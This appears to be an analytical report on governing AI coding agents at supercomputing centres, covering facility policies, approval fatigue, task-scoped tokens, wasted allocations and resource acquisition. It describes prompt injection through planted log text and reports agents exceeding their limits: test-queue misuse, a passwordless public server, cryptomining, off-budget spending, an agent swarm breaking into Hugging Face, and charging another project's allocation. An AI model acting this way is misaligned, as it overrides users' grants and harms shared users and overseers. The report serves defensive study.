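NERSC supplies a file of instructions for agents on Perlmutter but warns that the file doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. At Harvard, agents ran production work in queues reserved for tests, and one started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. An incident like that harms everyone who shares the machine, most of whom never agreed to the risk.

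Zheng and colleagues oppose a ban despite what they saw. They argue that it would give up the benefits of agents and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same command line, file system and scheduler as people do. Their data support the concern about enforcement, since nearly a fifth of the users they observed ran agents and a ban there would have immediately put hundreds of people in breach. Some would probably have moved their agents to their laptops, where the facility has less control over them.

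Under Arizona's rule, staff may stop activity that looks like an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended. This is more practical because staff don't have to prove that a language model was involved, but it could also stop the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers have long written ordinary scripts that resubmit failed jobs, and from the scheduler's side these scripts may look much like agents.

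The best justification for letting a script do what an agent may not is that the script's author chose its conditions in advance and anyone can read them. An agent's next step depends on whatever text it has just read, which may include an error message it misunderstands or an instruction that an attacker planted. This difference between scripts and agents matters a great deal when the agent is rewriting code and very little when it resubmits an unchanged job after a hardware failure, but Arizona's rule treats both cases the same way.

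Facilities that permit supervised agents tend to see the problem as an old one. In CHTC's *Research Computing Facilitation* (2026), Christina Koch, who leads Wisconsin's support for researchers, notes that people overloaded login nodes long before they had agents. AI has made such problems happen faster and more often, and Koch's response is better training, documentation and system guardrails. Permitting agents also gives a facility some influence over how they are used, since researchers who have to hide an agent are unlikely to use the safeguards a facility provides. Utah's copies of the harnesses include information about local machines and policies, and USC CARC adds its own safety layer.

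This approach relies on users' supervision, which weakens over time. NERSC warns of approval fatigue, in which users see so many routine requests that they stop reading them. Zheng and colleagues measured a median rate of about 210 commands an hour per agent. If only a quarter of those needed approval, the user would face nearly one request a minute. Holding users responsible gives them a reason to pay attention, but it doesn't restore a colleague's files if an agent deletes them.

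Facilities that ban agents and those that allow them differ less in practice than the word "ban" suggests. Arizona allows an agent to run commands that its user has approved, and NCAR's guidance is much the same. They mainly disagree with NERSC, which accepts an enforced technical boundary in place of some approvals. Arizona's rule makes no such exception.

A ban on unattended work seems reasonable for a centre that cannot reliably contain an agent. It is harder to justify where the facility can limit what an agent can spend, delete or overload. Nobody appears to have published incident rates from before and after such a rule, so both sides argue from individual cases and general experience.

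### One approval or 65?

In the materials scientist's study, it matters a great deal what the person is approving. The study's 65 jobs would use almost the whole allocation, and Slurm can queue them all with a single `sbatch` command as a job array, a group of similar jobs.

Under Arizona's rule, the scientist must explicitly approve the agent's actions. If the action is the `sbatch` command, one approval covers the whole study. Arizona also lists submitting many jobs among the actions an agent must never take unsupervised, so the scientist clearly should read the script first, but the policy does not require 65 separate approvals. At NCAR, the scientist would review the job script and contact the help desk before letting an agent run a large experiment. Purdue would require a time limit and the correct account, but apparently no approval.

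At half a minute each, a scientist could review 65 separate approval requests in just over half an hour, which is not much time for approving the use of an entire budget. But the scientist might catch very few errors this way. If each request shows only the name of a script, the scientist cannot see that an input file has the wrong temperature. A single table of all 65 compositions and temperatures, with the node count and time limit, would make that error much easier to spot. The Oak Ridge plant study already uses this kind of approval.

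With a single approval for all the jobs, a mistake common to them could use up the whole allocation. The usual advice for human users, to start small, is a good remedy. TACC tells them to begin with a couple of nodes and jobs of about five minutes, and a two-node, five-minute test uses only about 0.17 node-hours. The scientist could then approve one full-size job and check its output before releasing the other 64. A correct first job counts towards the study, so the check uses no extra node-hours, while a faulty one wastes 768 node-hours, or about 1.5 percent of the allocation.

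The rules differ most on failed jobs. The scientist asked the agent to handle failures, but Arizona prohibits an agent from resubmitting jobs based on earlier results without approval. A job that crashes on Friday night would therefore wait until someone looks at it, which uses no node-hours but may delay the study by a weekend. Purdue's rules would let the agent fix the script and resubmit it immediately.

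For this project, the slower rule is safer than it looks because only 80 node-hours are left over. If a job fails in its twelfth hour, the agent cannot repeat it at full length without giving up one of the other alloys, and the scientist should choose which one.

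## Can a facility tell an agent's actions from its user's?

All of these rules are hard to apply because staff usually can't tell whether a person or an agent issued a command. If a scientist's agent submits a job, Slurm records it under the scientist's name, just as it would if the scientist had submitted it.

The method that Zheng and colleagues used at Harvard detects some agents, but probably not those running on laptops. NERSC warns that an agent that connects over SSH from outside "appears as you the user".

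### Three checks that an agent passes

At login, the facility verifies a key, or a password and a second factor, and ties the session to one account. When a command opens a file, the operating system compares the file's permissions with that account and its groups. Before a job runs, the scheduler confirms that the account may charge the project and that the job fits the queue's limits.

Suppose the materials scientist also belongs to a battery project and asks an agent to find out why an alloy job failed. If the agent opens the battery project's data and submits a job on that project's budget, it passes every check. The checks cover whether the login is valid and whether the scientist is allowed to read the data and use the node-hours, but not why the command was issued.

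The same gap exists for people, but it matters less because a person normally knows why they typed something, while an agent may be acting on text that somebody else wrote.

### The hijacked agent

Jie Li of Texas Tech University named this problem the "hijacked authorized agent" in the July 2026 position paper *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*. Such an agent acts outside its assigned task because of something it came across in ordinary work, even though the user's account and the agent's own settings permit each action. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for instructions. Influence over a job log, a shared file, a tool's description or another agent's message may be enough for an attacker, who doesn't have to steal a password, gain administrator rights or alter the model.

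In Li's example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in project A. Misleading text in a log leads the agent to read project B's files or launch an unrelated job. The facility might record this only as permitted activity by that user. The agent has exceeded the authority implied by the debugging task, but nobody had written that limit in a form software could enforce.

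Shared storage on supercomputers makes this worse, because files can stay there long after their author has logged out, and an agent may read a misleading one weeks later. A debugging agent also can't ignore logs, because they contain the evidence it needs, and it often has access to scheduler commands while it reads them.

Li is concerned with deliberate attacks, but an agent that misreads a genuine error message could stray into project B in the same way. Safeguards against hijacking would therefore be useful even if attacks are rare.

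Li compares six kinds of control that facilities or agent operators may already have:

| Control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login checks | Who the user is | Whether the user asked for this action |
| File permissions | Which files the account may use | Whether the current task needs them |
| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much computing the account used | Whether the user wanted that job |
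| Separation between users | That users can't interfere with one another | An agent that goes astray within one user's session |
| Monitoring of data transfers | What moves over the channels that staff watch | Data that leaves in a normal request to the language model |
| A log of the agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether it was following its task or misleading text |

A complete log alone would not settle the case in the last row. It would show that the agent opened the battery data, but a reader who didn't know what the scientist had asked for couldn't tell whether that was wrong. Li therefore wants the software that runs an agent to record the task as well and link later actions to it.

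Li tested no models and gives no estimate of how often such attacks succeed. A benchmark called TaskBound was still in development. It will give agents supercomputing tasks with explicit limits and check whether misleading material can draw them beyond those limits. No TaskBound results appear to have come out since, so nobody knows how often agents on real supercomputers get hijacked.

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, tested one defence, a program that checks each job against a fixed policy before the job can start. It blocked all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. Metere's company makes the program, and the test used a small model on one workstation, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a large shared machine.

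### Keys that expire and tokens that do less

The simplest remedy is to give an agent a credential that soon expires. NERSC issues SSH keys that last about 24 hours. A thief who copies a key can't use it for long, and once it expires, an agent on the user's laptop can't open new connections until the user gets another.

But a key that expires after 24 hours does little to stop a hijacked agent, which could issue thousands of commands in that time at the rate Zheng and colleagues measured. An agent on a login node doesn't need the key once its session has started, and jobs already in the queue will run after the key expires. Similarly, LUMI's rule about who may hold a key governs only which agents can connect, not what they do afterwards.

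A facility can also restrict what a credential can be used for. Programs that use a web interface usually identify themselves with a token, a string of characters sent with each request. NERSC's *Authentication* describes the graded credentials that programs use to obtain these tokens, which last about ten minutes. A "green" credential lasts 60 days and works from many network addresses, but it allows only operations that would do limited damage if the credential were stolen. Only a "red" credential can submit jobs or run arbitrary commands. It works from just two ranges of addresses and expires after 48 hours, or after 30 days if the user's software has passed a security review.

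These grades would let a scientist give a green credential to an agent that needs only low-risk operations. They are less useful for the parameter study, where the agent would need a red credential to submit its jobs and could then run any other command too. Even a credential limited to submitting jobs would not prevent this, because a job script can contain any command. The 48-hour limit is more useful here because the scientist would have to return every two days for the agent to keep submitting jobs.

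### One request at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge has gone further and ties each token to one project. Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues (2025), in *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, describe its Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M), an interface for scientific instruments, automated workflows and AI agents. A job submitted this way goes through the following steps:

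1. A user logs in to the facility's web portal, selects a project and creates a token with chosen permissions and an expiry date.
2. The user gives the token to the agent, which attaches it to a request to submit a job. The request travels over an encrypted connection.
3. S3M checks the user's identity, the user's projects and their access to the machine. It rejects a request that fails any of these checks before the request reaches an internal service.
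4. S3M sends the approved request to Slurm, which queues the job.
5. S3M logs the request and the communication between its own services, so that staff can trace what happened.

The job then runs under a separate account belonging to the project, as OLCF's *Get a Token* explains. If the alloy project were at Oak Ridge, Slurm would list the agent's jobs under the project's automation account and the scientist's own jobs under the scientist's name. Staff could then tell the two apart, as long as the scientist used the interface only for the agent. An ordinary script can use the same interface, so the account name doesn't prove that a language model was involved.

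This arrangement also makes it harder to see which person was responsible. Several members of a project can create tokens, and their jobs would all carry the same account name. Each token has a unique identifier, so staff can presumably use S3M's logs to find who created it. A draft policy in OLCF's *Overview* makes that person responsible for any misuse, even if accidental.

In Li's example, the project limit is an improvement. A token for project A can't be used to charge project B, and a job running under project A's account presumably can't read project B's private files. But this protection disappears if the agent also has a command line under the user's account, because it can then use the user's full access.

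The token still contains very little information about the task. OLCF's *Tokens* lists the details that a program can look up, including the project, the account, the expiry date and whether the token works only once. The user also writes a description when creating the token. The scientist could enter "diagnose the failed alloy job", but the documentation mentions no check that compares requests with this text. For jobs, OLCF's *Compute* describes one permission for full access and another for read-only access, neither of which sets a maximum number of nodes.

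S3M is also still in an early release that OLCF recommends only for testing. Its job-submission service covers four machines, but not Frontier.

### A common interface, with different credentials

The Department of Energy is developing a common interface, which grew out of its Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI) programme, so that the same program can work at many of its sites. According to AmSC's *IRI-API*, a page from the department's American Science Cloud, the interface covers jobs, files, allocations and machine status. Early users of the cloud can try it, as can users of any facility that has opened its own version. NERSC has a version, which Docs.rs' *iri-client 0.1.4* supports, and Argonne offers one for Aurora, Polaris and Crux.

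Argonne's version handles projects differently from S3M. Each request specifies the project to charge and the files to use, so an agent working on project A could put project B in its next request, and the request would succeed if the user belonged to both. Some users can also change permissions and delete files through the interface. The token comes from the user's own login and lasts 48 hours, and software can renew it for up to seven days. The documentation describes no way to limit the token to one project or to read-only access.

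At Oak Ridge, a person fixes the project when creating a token, while at Argonne the program sets it in every request. This difference matters more for overseeing agents than whether the two laboratories use the same request format. A common format could even increase the damage from a hijacked agent with credentials for several sites, because the agent could use the same commands at all of them.

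### Should an agent have its own identity?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) thinks a facility can tell an agent's actions from its user's. Its 2026 post *Back to the Future*, by two NIST security specialists, warns that an agent with a user's local account can impersonate the user and act with the user's broad access. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system operating it.

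A job record could then show which agent had acted for which scientist. Staff could suspend the agent without locking out the scientist, or put a tighter limit on the agent's jobs. The facility could also count how many incidents involve agents.

NIST's work on distinguishing an agent's actions from its user's is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a demonstration project. The project would explore how to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to its user and record what the agent did. The paper's examples involve office work, computer security and software development, so a supercomputing centre would have to adapt the results.

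The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as a potential one and is collecting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.)

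A separate identity doesn't solve Li's problem by itself. A hijacked agent with its own identity would log in correctly and might still have permission to read the battery data. Staff would know which program had read the data, but not whether the task required it. To know that, they would need the agent's permissions to depend on the task.

### A token for the parameter study

Li calls this task-scoped authority, meaning that the agent gets only the permissions its current task needs, rather than all of its user's permissions. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) gave the US government similar advice on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

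The parameter study is a good test, because the scientist knows almost exactly what it involves. A token for it might have these limits:

| Limit | Value for the study | Available in Oak Ridge's or NERSC's credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Project | The alloy project only | Yes, at Oak Ridge |
| Operations | Submit jobs, check them and cancel its own | Partly; both can withhold job submission |
| Each job | 64 nodes, 12 hours, regular class | No documented setting |
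| Total computing | 50,000 node-hours, including failed runs | No documented setting |
| Files | Read the inputs and write to one results directory | No documented setting for single directories |
| Program | The simulation and inputs that the scientist approved | No documented setting |
| Lifetime | Two weeks | Yes, though NERSC would require a security review |

With this token, the agent couldn't open the battery data, pay extra for a faster queue or delete a colleague's results. It also couldn't create a second agent with wider permissions than its own.

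The scientist wants the agent to deal with failures, but a limit of 65 jobs would rule out every retry. It would be better to limit total node-hours, setting aside 768 when a job joins the queue and returning whatever the job hasn't used when it ends. Once all 65 jobs are in the queue, 80 node-hours remain, enough to run 64 nodes for 75 minutes. The agent could therefore repeat failed jobs without asking until the failed runs added up to 75 minutes.

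A job that crashes after four minutes uses about 4.3 node-hours, so the agent could handle 18 such crashes without waiting for the scientist. The token would block a full-length retry of a job that failed in its twelfth hour. The service that enforces the limit would need to keep its own running count of usage, since NERSC updates its totals only once a day.

None of these numbers would stop the agent from using the wrong temperature. In one of Metere's tests, 12 of 16 agents ran a simulation with its default settings instead of the temperature they had been given, and the policy check allowed every run. A stricter token could include a digital fingerprint of each approved input file, so a job with an altered file wouldn't start. The agent would then have to ask before repairing an input, which seems reasonable here. But if the scientist had approved a file with the wrong temperature, the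 fingerprint check would allow that file and block a corrected one.

It is less clear where a facility should enforce all this. Li leaves open whether the agent's software, the scheduler, the file system or a separate monitor should do it. An interface like S3M is a convenient place to check the size and cost of jobs, provided the agent has no other way to submit them. But it can't control which files a script opens while running on a compute node. The facility would need a restricted account or a sandbox for that.

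The token also can't control what the agent's software sends to the company that runs the model. Its best protection is to keep the agent from reading protected data.

### What if nobody knows the scope yet?

The main objection to task-scoped authority is that research often doesn't have a fixed scope. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable", and Li lists exploratory science as an open problem. An agent diagnosing a failed job may trace the fault to a library in a colleague's directory, and from there to a file in another project. If its token doesn't cover those places, the agent has to stop. After this happens a few times, many users will probably ask for a token that covers everything, which is no safer than letting the agent use their own account.

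One reply is to limit the possible damage and leave the scientific choices open. A scientist who can't predict which alloys will look promising can still allow the agent 5,000 node-hours, enough for six full-size jobs, before it has to report back, and let it read widely but write to only one directory. These limits work well against excessive computer use and accidental deletion, but much less well against leaks, because the agent can send what it reads to the model's provider.

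A facility could also start an agent with a narrow token and widen it when the agent requests more access. The scientist would then approve occasional changes of scope instead of every command. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as another way to reduce approval fatigue. But a hijacked agent can also request wider access, and may give a plausible reason taken from the same misleading log. The scientist would have to ask why an alloy problem requires battery data, and might not do so when tired or rushed.

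A facility could also let the work continue and raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its stated scope. Hayum and colleagues suggest attaching "agent intention statements" to agents so that operators can compare the agents' behaviour with their stated goals. This would interfere less with exploratory work, but it would probably produce many false alarms, and an alarm can't restore deleted files or recover node-hours already used.

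The objection is strongest for debugging and open-ended research, where each step depends on the last result. It is much weaker for most of the unattended work that researchers have described in detail so far. The 100 protein simulations on Polaris and the 2,304-material screening on Aurora both had a clear scope before the agents started, so a task-scoped token would have caused those researchers little trouble. Debugging will be harder to protect, because an agent looking for an unknown fault needs broad access and has to read a lot of text that its user didn't write.

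## Could an agent use more computing than it was meant to?

An agent can usually use as much computing time as its user can, because neither Oak Ridge nor NERSC documents a credential with a cap on node-hours. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked can use too much through an ordinary error. NERSC warns that mistaken commands may "waste allocation time, overload file systems, or launch unintended jobs".

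An agent can use too much computing in four ways. It can overload a shared service, such as the scheduler. It can waste node-hours on runs its task didn't need. It can use more of the project's allocation than its user intended, or more than the project has. Or it can obtain computing that nobody granted it, such as another project's time. The first three are usually accidents. The fourth can be an accident too, but it also worries AI safety researchers because an agent might have a reason to do it.

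### Overloading shared services

An agent can overload a service without using any node-hours, so the problem won't show in the project's balance. For example, ALCF warns that repeated failed connections can trigger a login-node block. If this happens on a Friday night, the block might inconvenience people until Monday, because somebody has to know about it before lifting it. ALCF advises users to test the connection before letting an agent use it in a loop.

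An agent can also overload the scheduler while it waits for a job, because the simplest way to check on the job is to run a status command again and again. LUMI forbids tools from doing this every few seconds because frequent queries can slow its scheduler, Slurm, for everyone and have made it stop responding. LUMI has also blocked users who overloaded Slurm, until they could prove that they had fixed their tools.

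NERSC suggests waiting about five minutes between repeated commands. At that rate, an agent would check on a 12-hour job 144 times. If it checked each of 65 jobs separately every two seconds, it would send almost 2,000 queries a minute.

An agent can slow a login node just by staying open. Discoverer, a supercomputer centre in Bulgaria, recorded a Claude Code session that had gone about 230 megabytes over a 4-gigabyte memory threshold. Such a threshold slows a program but doesn't stop it. The node's load average, roughly the number of tasks running or waiting, reached almost 41 on a machine that can run 32 at once. Discoverer attributes the high load to the memory shortage, not to heavy processor use.

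People's own scripts cause the same problems, but an agent may write a new waiting loop for every task. A user who fixes one loop can't be sure the next won't cause the same problems, which makes LUMI's condition for lifting a block harder to meet.

### Wasting an allocation

Waste is hard to spot because a busy node looks the same whether or not anyone needs its result. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste by giving AI agents small research questions and a machine with four GPUs (eight in one task), then comparing each agent's time to a correct answer with that of a careful schedule.

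The researchers simulated the GPUs. When an agent's script started a training run, the simulator found a matching run already recorded on real hardware and returned the recorded numbers at the recorded pace, so an eight-hour job still took eight hours. Because the runs were recorded, the researchers knew the right answers in advance and could run hundreds of tests without paying for GPUs.

In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. (An optimizer adjusts a model's parameters during training.) It is clear within half an hour that eight of them can't meet the task's criteria, so a careful engineer would stop those early and finish in 4 hours. Claude trained every candidate to the end, 50 runs in all, and gave the right answer after 19 hours. Its GPUs were busy 93 percent of the time, which would look excellent on most monitoring dashboards. The model's tokens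 cost about $2, while the GPU time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices.

Across nine tasks and eight models, agents working without help used 52 percent of their GPU time for work needed to reach the answer and 22 percent for unneeded work. The GPUs sat idle for the remaining 26 percent.

Simple instructions didn't solve this. When the researchers told two of the models to keep every GPU busy, fewer GPUs sat idle while jobs were ready to run, but the share of unneeded work rose from 21 to 26 percent. On the optimizer question, some attempts without help had skipped a few of the 50 training runs, but with the instruction, every attempt ran all 50.

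A new harness worked much better. It makes the agent write a plan before anything runs, listing the jobs needed to answer the question and the early results that would make other jobs unnecessary. An ordinary program then starts the jobs in a sensible order and calls the agent when a result needs judging. If the agent rejects a candidate, the program cancels its remaining jobs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected six candidates within half an hour, which removed 21 of the 36 planned evaluations. It answered in 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in a run without the harness.

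Across five models, the harness removed 82 percent of the extra time. It removed about 90 percent for the three Claude models, but only 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 48 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

These figures don't measure how much agents waste in general. Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which waste persisted after the simple fixes, and they tuned the harness on the same nine tasks. They also had no human control group, and people waste GPU time too. In a 2019 study they cite of a production cluster, successful jobs spent an average of 62 percent of their GPU time after coming within 0.1 percent of their best training result.

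The split between idle time and unneeded work would also be different in a supercomputer's charges. In ComputeWise, the agent held its GPUs until it answered, so all of its idle time counted. On Perlmutter, an agent that submits each run as a separate job isn't charged for the gaps between jobs. It would still be charged for unneeded work, which made up about 30 percent of the busy time in these tests.

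The materials scientist needs all 65 runs if the aim is a complete table. If the aim is only to find which alloys stay stable at every temperature, one failure rules an alloy out and its remaining runs are unnecessary. An agent told to "run the study" may well finish them anyway.

### How much does an unattended campaign use?

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents in detail how four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with an eight-GPU node, spent 104 hours improving a small open-weight language model. The agents chose the data, wrote the training programs and decided what to try next, with no research advice from people. By the end, the model scored about as well as the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

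The agents had 3,315 GPU-hours available, and their jobs occupied 93 percent of them. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which 9 percent was for the agents' use of Claude. GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1 percent of the GPU-hours, because the system ran jobs in the background and woke an agent when a result arrived. Athanor therefore had much less idle time than ComputeWise, although its GPUs were computing for only about 75 percent of the available hours.

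It is harder to say how much of that computing was worthwhile. The last six points of the score, from about 60 to 66, cost about $8,000. Whether that was wasteful depends on how much those points matter, and the agents were simply told to raise the score as high as possible.

The campaign also relied partly on an operator, who had to recover three of the four nodes after the cloud platform took them back and who decided how long the campaign would last.

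Athanor was small by supercomputing standards. If the alloy study ran on Perlmutter's GPU nodes, which have four GPUs each, one of its 65 jobs would use 3,072 GPU-hours in 12 hours. Athanor's jobs used almost exactly that many in four days, although Perlmutter's GPUs are older.

### Overspending

NERSC charges for a job only as it runs and updates its totals once a day. An agent that queues all 65 alloy jobs and then checks the project's balance will therefore still see 50,000 node-hours. Even if it checks before every submission, it may see the previous day's balance. NERSC also waits for the daily update before it restricts a project that has run out of node-hours.

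Suppose each simulation runs correctly for its full 12 hours, but the last line of the script calls a plotting program that isn't installed. Slurm records a failure. The scientist has told the agent to deal with failures, so it resubmits the job unchanged, although the results it needs are already on disk. Each repeat uses 768 node-hours, so 65 of them would use up the allocation.

The damage depends largely on whether the agent waits for one job to finish before submitting the next. A single job on 64 nodes can use at most 64 node-hours an hour, or 1,536 a day. An agent that repeats one job at a time would use about 8 percent of the allocation over a weekend and would need more than a month to use it all. If the agent submits all 65 jobs together, they all have the same fault and will have used up the allocation by the time they finish, and the agent may then submit another 65.

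One user may queue 5,000 jobs in Perlmutter's regular class. If each were this size, they would commit the project to 3.84 million node-hours. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists 1.25 million node-hours as available on Perlmutter's GPU nodes for all projects in ALCC, one of the department's main allocation programmes. The machine would need weeks to run all 5,000 jobs, so somebody would have time to cancel most of them.

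An agent can also use too much of its allocation while trying to conserve it. Perlmutter has a "preempt" class for jobs that can tolerate interruption. On GPU nodes, NERSC charges these jobs the full rate for the first two hours and a quarter of the rate afterwards, so an uninterrupted 12-hour alloy run would use 288 node-hours of the allocation instead of 768. An agent asked to be economical has good reason to choose this class. But NERSC charges every job in it for at least two hours, however soon the job stops. If the run crashed after four minutes, the charge would be 128 node-hours, compared with 4.3 in the regular class. A loop that kept resubmitting the crashing job could exhaust the allocation in 391 attempts, which is about 26 hours of running time plus time in the queue.

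Facilities treat overdrawn projects differently. In NERSC's free class, the agent's loop could continue at no charge. Oak Ridge also lets an overdrawn project keep running at lower priority, and it can delay the loss of priority but doesn't issue refunds, according to OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025). At Argonne, a positive balance helps raise a job's priority, according to ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*.

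Some European centres are stricter. Isambard, a British service, runs a job only if the project has enough credit left to cover it. In Sweden, NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits* prevents a project from scheduling more than its monthly allocation of GPU hours at once. Either rule would probably stop the agent's second batch of 65 jobs, but neither would stop the first.

The American approach makes sense for people because it keeps the machine busy and lets a group that runs out of computing time a week before a deadline still finish its work, though slowly. But a low priority isn't much of a signal for an agent to stop. A scientist who sees jobs slow to a crawl will usually ask why, whereas an agent may just keep waiting and resubmitting.

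### Why might an agent seek more computing?

In all of these cases, the agent uses computing that its user was entitled to use, or that the facility lets an exhausted project have. Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent might also acquire computing nobody offered it, because more resources help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made versions of this argument well before language-model agents existed. Applied to computing, it goes roughly like this:

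1. The agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses actions that it expects to help.
2. More computing would help with most goals, because the agent could try more options or check its work more thoroughly.
3. The agent can find a way to get more than it was given.
4. Nothing that the agent has learned or been told outweighs the benefit of taking it.

If all four are true, the agent will take the extra computing even though nobody asked it to. It doesn't have to be hostile towards people or interested in computers for their own sake.

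The argument that an agent could use more computing than it was meant to doesn't depend on the agent having a lasting goal. Persistence within one task may be enough, and the harness keeps returning the agent to its task until the task is finished. This weakens the common objection that language models don't have goals in this sense, since they produce likely continuations of text and much of what looks like ambition may be imitation.

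The claim that more computing always helps is easier to dispute. Many tasks have an end, and a 66th run adds nothing to a 65-run study. Agents also often leave computing unused. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six models $2,500 across five runs to improve another AI model, and the models spent between 6 and 83 percent of it. Four further runs with twice the budget did not use it up either. The claim is therefore much weaker for tasks that the agent considers finished than for tasks where another attempt might always succeed.

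Whether an agent can get more computing than intended depends on where it runs, and a well-contained agent may have no opportunity. The hardest question is whether an agent that could take more would have reasons not to that outweigh the benefit. Developers train models to respect limits, and an agent that reliably does so won't take extra computing, however useful. Asking the user for more is also usually easier and less risky than taking it without permission. But training that rewards an agent only for finishing a task may also teach it to treat limits as obstacles to get around.

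### Three incidents

There is some evidence that agents take computing they were not given, though none of it comes from a national laboratory. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI model called ROME diverted GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had requested. Meng and colleagues stopped one RSIGym run after the agent had spent about six cents outside its metered budget. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models taking internal security tests in July 2026 pooled computing across separate runs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

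ROME's mining had no obvious use in its programming tasks. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, but doesn't explain what the agent stood to gain. The incident is good evidence that a trained agent can ignore the limits it was supposed to work within, but weak evidence that the agent wanted more computing to achieve something.

The RSIGym agent spent money outside its budget soon after starting, when it presumably still had most of its $500. This gave it access to models that the experiment hadn't permitted. The amount was just six cents, but a spending limit works only if all spending goes through it.

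The OpenAI incident fits the argument best. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that the group's actions were arguably unauthorised, but still leaned towards pursuing the goal.

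The difficulty of the tasks seems to have mattered a great deal. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This supports the idea that agents are under the most pressure to find more resources when they can't finish a task and have no acceptable way to give up.

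The July incident doesn't apply directly to a scientist's coding assistant. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards, on tests that involved breaking into software, and the main model was an internal one. A materials study involves no such task. But some scientific problems may have no solution, such as a simulation that won't converge at any setting. A scientist can reduce the pressure to keep trying by telling the agent when to stop and report failure.

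### How people have misused research computers

People used research clusters without permission long before agents did, usually to mine cryptocurrency. In March 2014, the inspector general's office at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-supported computing at two universities to generate bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests, and both found possible attempts to hide the activity. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended the researcher government-wide.

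A Harvard student set up an operation to mine the cryptocurrency dogecoin on an earlier research cluster with 14,000 processor cores. Harvard permanently banned the student from its research computing facilities, according to International Business Times' *Harvard University Student Caught Abusing 14,000-Core Supercomputer to Mine Dogecoins*.

Outsiders have also used supercomputers without permission. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* describes a series of break-ins, mostly in Germany, after which one Bavarian centre disconnected a computing cluster from the internet. An administrator at Clemson University in South Carolina became suspicious when the Palmetto cluster was running at full capacity although no researchers were using it, according to AVNetwork's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

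In the NSF case, each dollar of bitcoin took at least $15 of computing to mine. Mining at that rate is profitable only if someone else pays for the computing, which is why a free research account is attractive. An agent has no obvious use for the money, so the usual human motive doesn't fit agents well, although ROME still mined cryptocurrency.

The penalties also work less well on agents. A permanent ban is a serious threat to a researcher's career, but there is little reason to expect it to influence an agent. It may still lead the account holder to watch the agent more closely.

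These are only the cases that someone caught, and none of the accounts includes a rate of misuse, so it is unknown whether agents use computing time they weren't granted more or less often than people do.

### What is different at a scientific facility

A scientific allocation is fixed, and getting more normally involves a person, whereas a company's cloud account may let an agent rent more machines until somebody notices the bill. Typical awards are also modest. Oak Ridge's discretionary programme usually gives a project 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. Larger programmes set their own limits. The DOE Office of Science, for example, does not review ALCC proposals that ask for more than 2 million of that programme's 20 million node-hours on Frontier.

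If a NERSC project runs out of computing time, its principal investigator or a deputy can request more through a form that asks for a justification. An allocation manager then reviews the request, according to NERSC's *Requesting an Increase in Allocation*. At Oak Ridge, a council meets weekly to review special requests, such as longer time limits or a reserved block of nodes. These reviews are a real obstacle to an agent trying to get more computing without its user's knowledge.

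They are much less useful if the user passes on what the agent wrote. An agent can draft a persuasive justification, and it may sincerely describe 65 repeats of a faulty job as necessary work. An allocation manager who reads only the form would be unlikely to notice. The principal investigator is more likely to catch this by checking what the first 50,000 node-hours produced before asking for more.

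Queues also slow an agent down. Computing it wasn't granted still has to go through the scheduler, where a large job may wait for hours or days, giving people time to notice it. But waiting also gives an agent a reason to look for something faster. The agents at Harvard that ran production work in queues reserved for tests were taking better service than they had been granted, though in a small way. NERSC can suspend an account for running production work in its debug class.

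Many users belong to several projects, which makes it easier for an agent to use computing time it wasn't granted. When the alloy project runs out of time, NERSC stops new charges to that project but doesn't restrict the materials scientist's account, because the battery project still has time left. NERSC's documentation gives users a few options at that point, including submitting the job under a different project that has enough time.

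This is sensible advice for a person. But an agent that has just had an alloy job rejected may find the same page, change the project name in the batch script and run the job on the battery project's allocation. Slurm would accept the job because the scientist belongs to both projects, and the battery group might not find out until its own balance ran low. The agent would only have to treat a rejected job as a problem to fix, with no hacking or unusual ambition. An agent therefore seems much more likely to take ungranted computing on these machines this way than through anything resembling the July incident.

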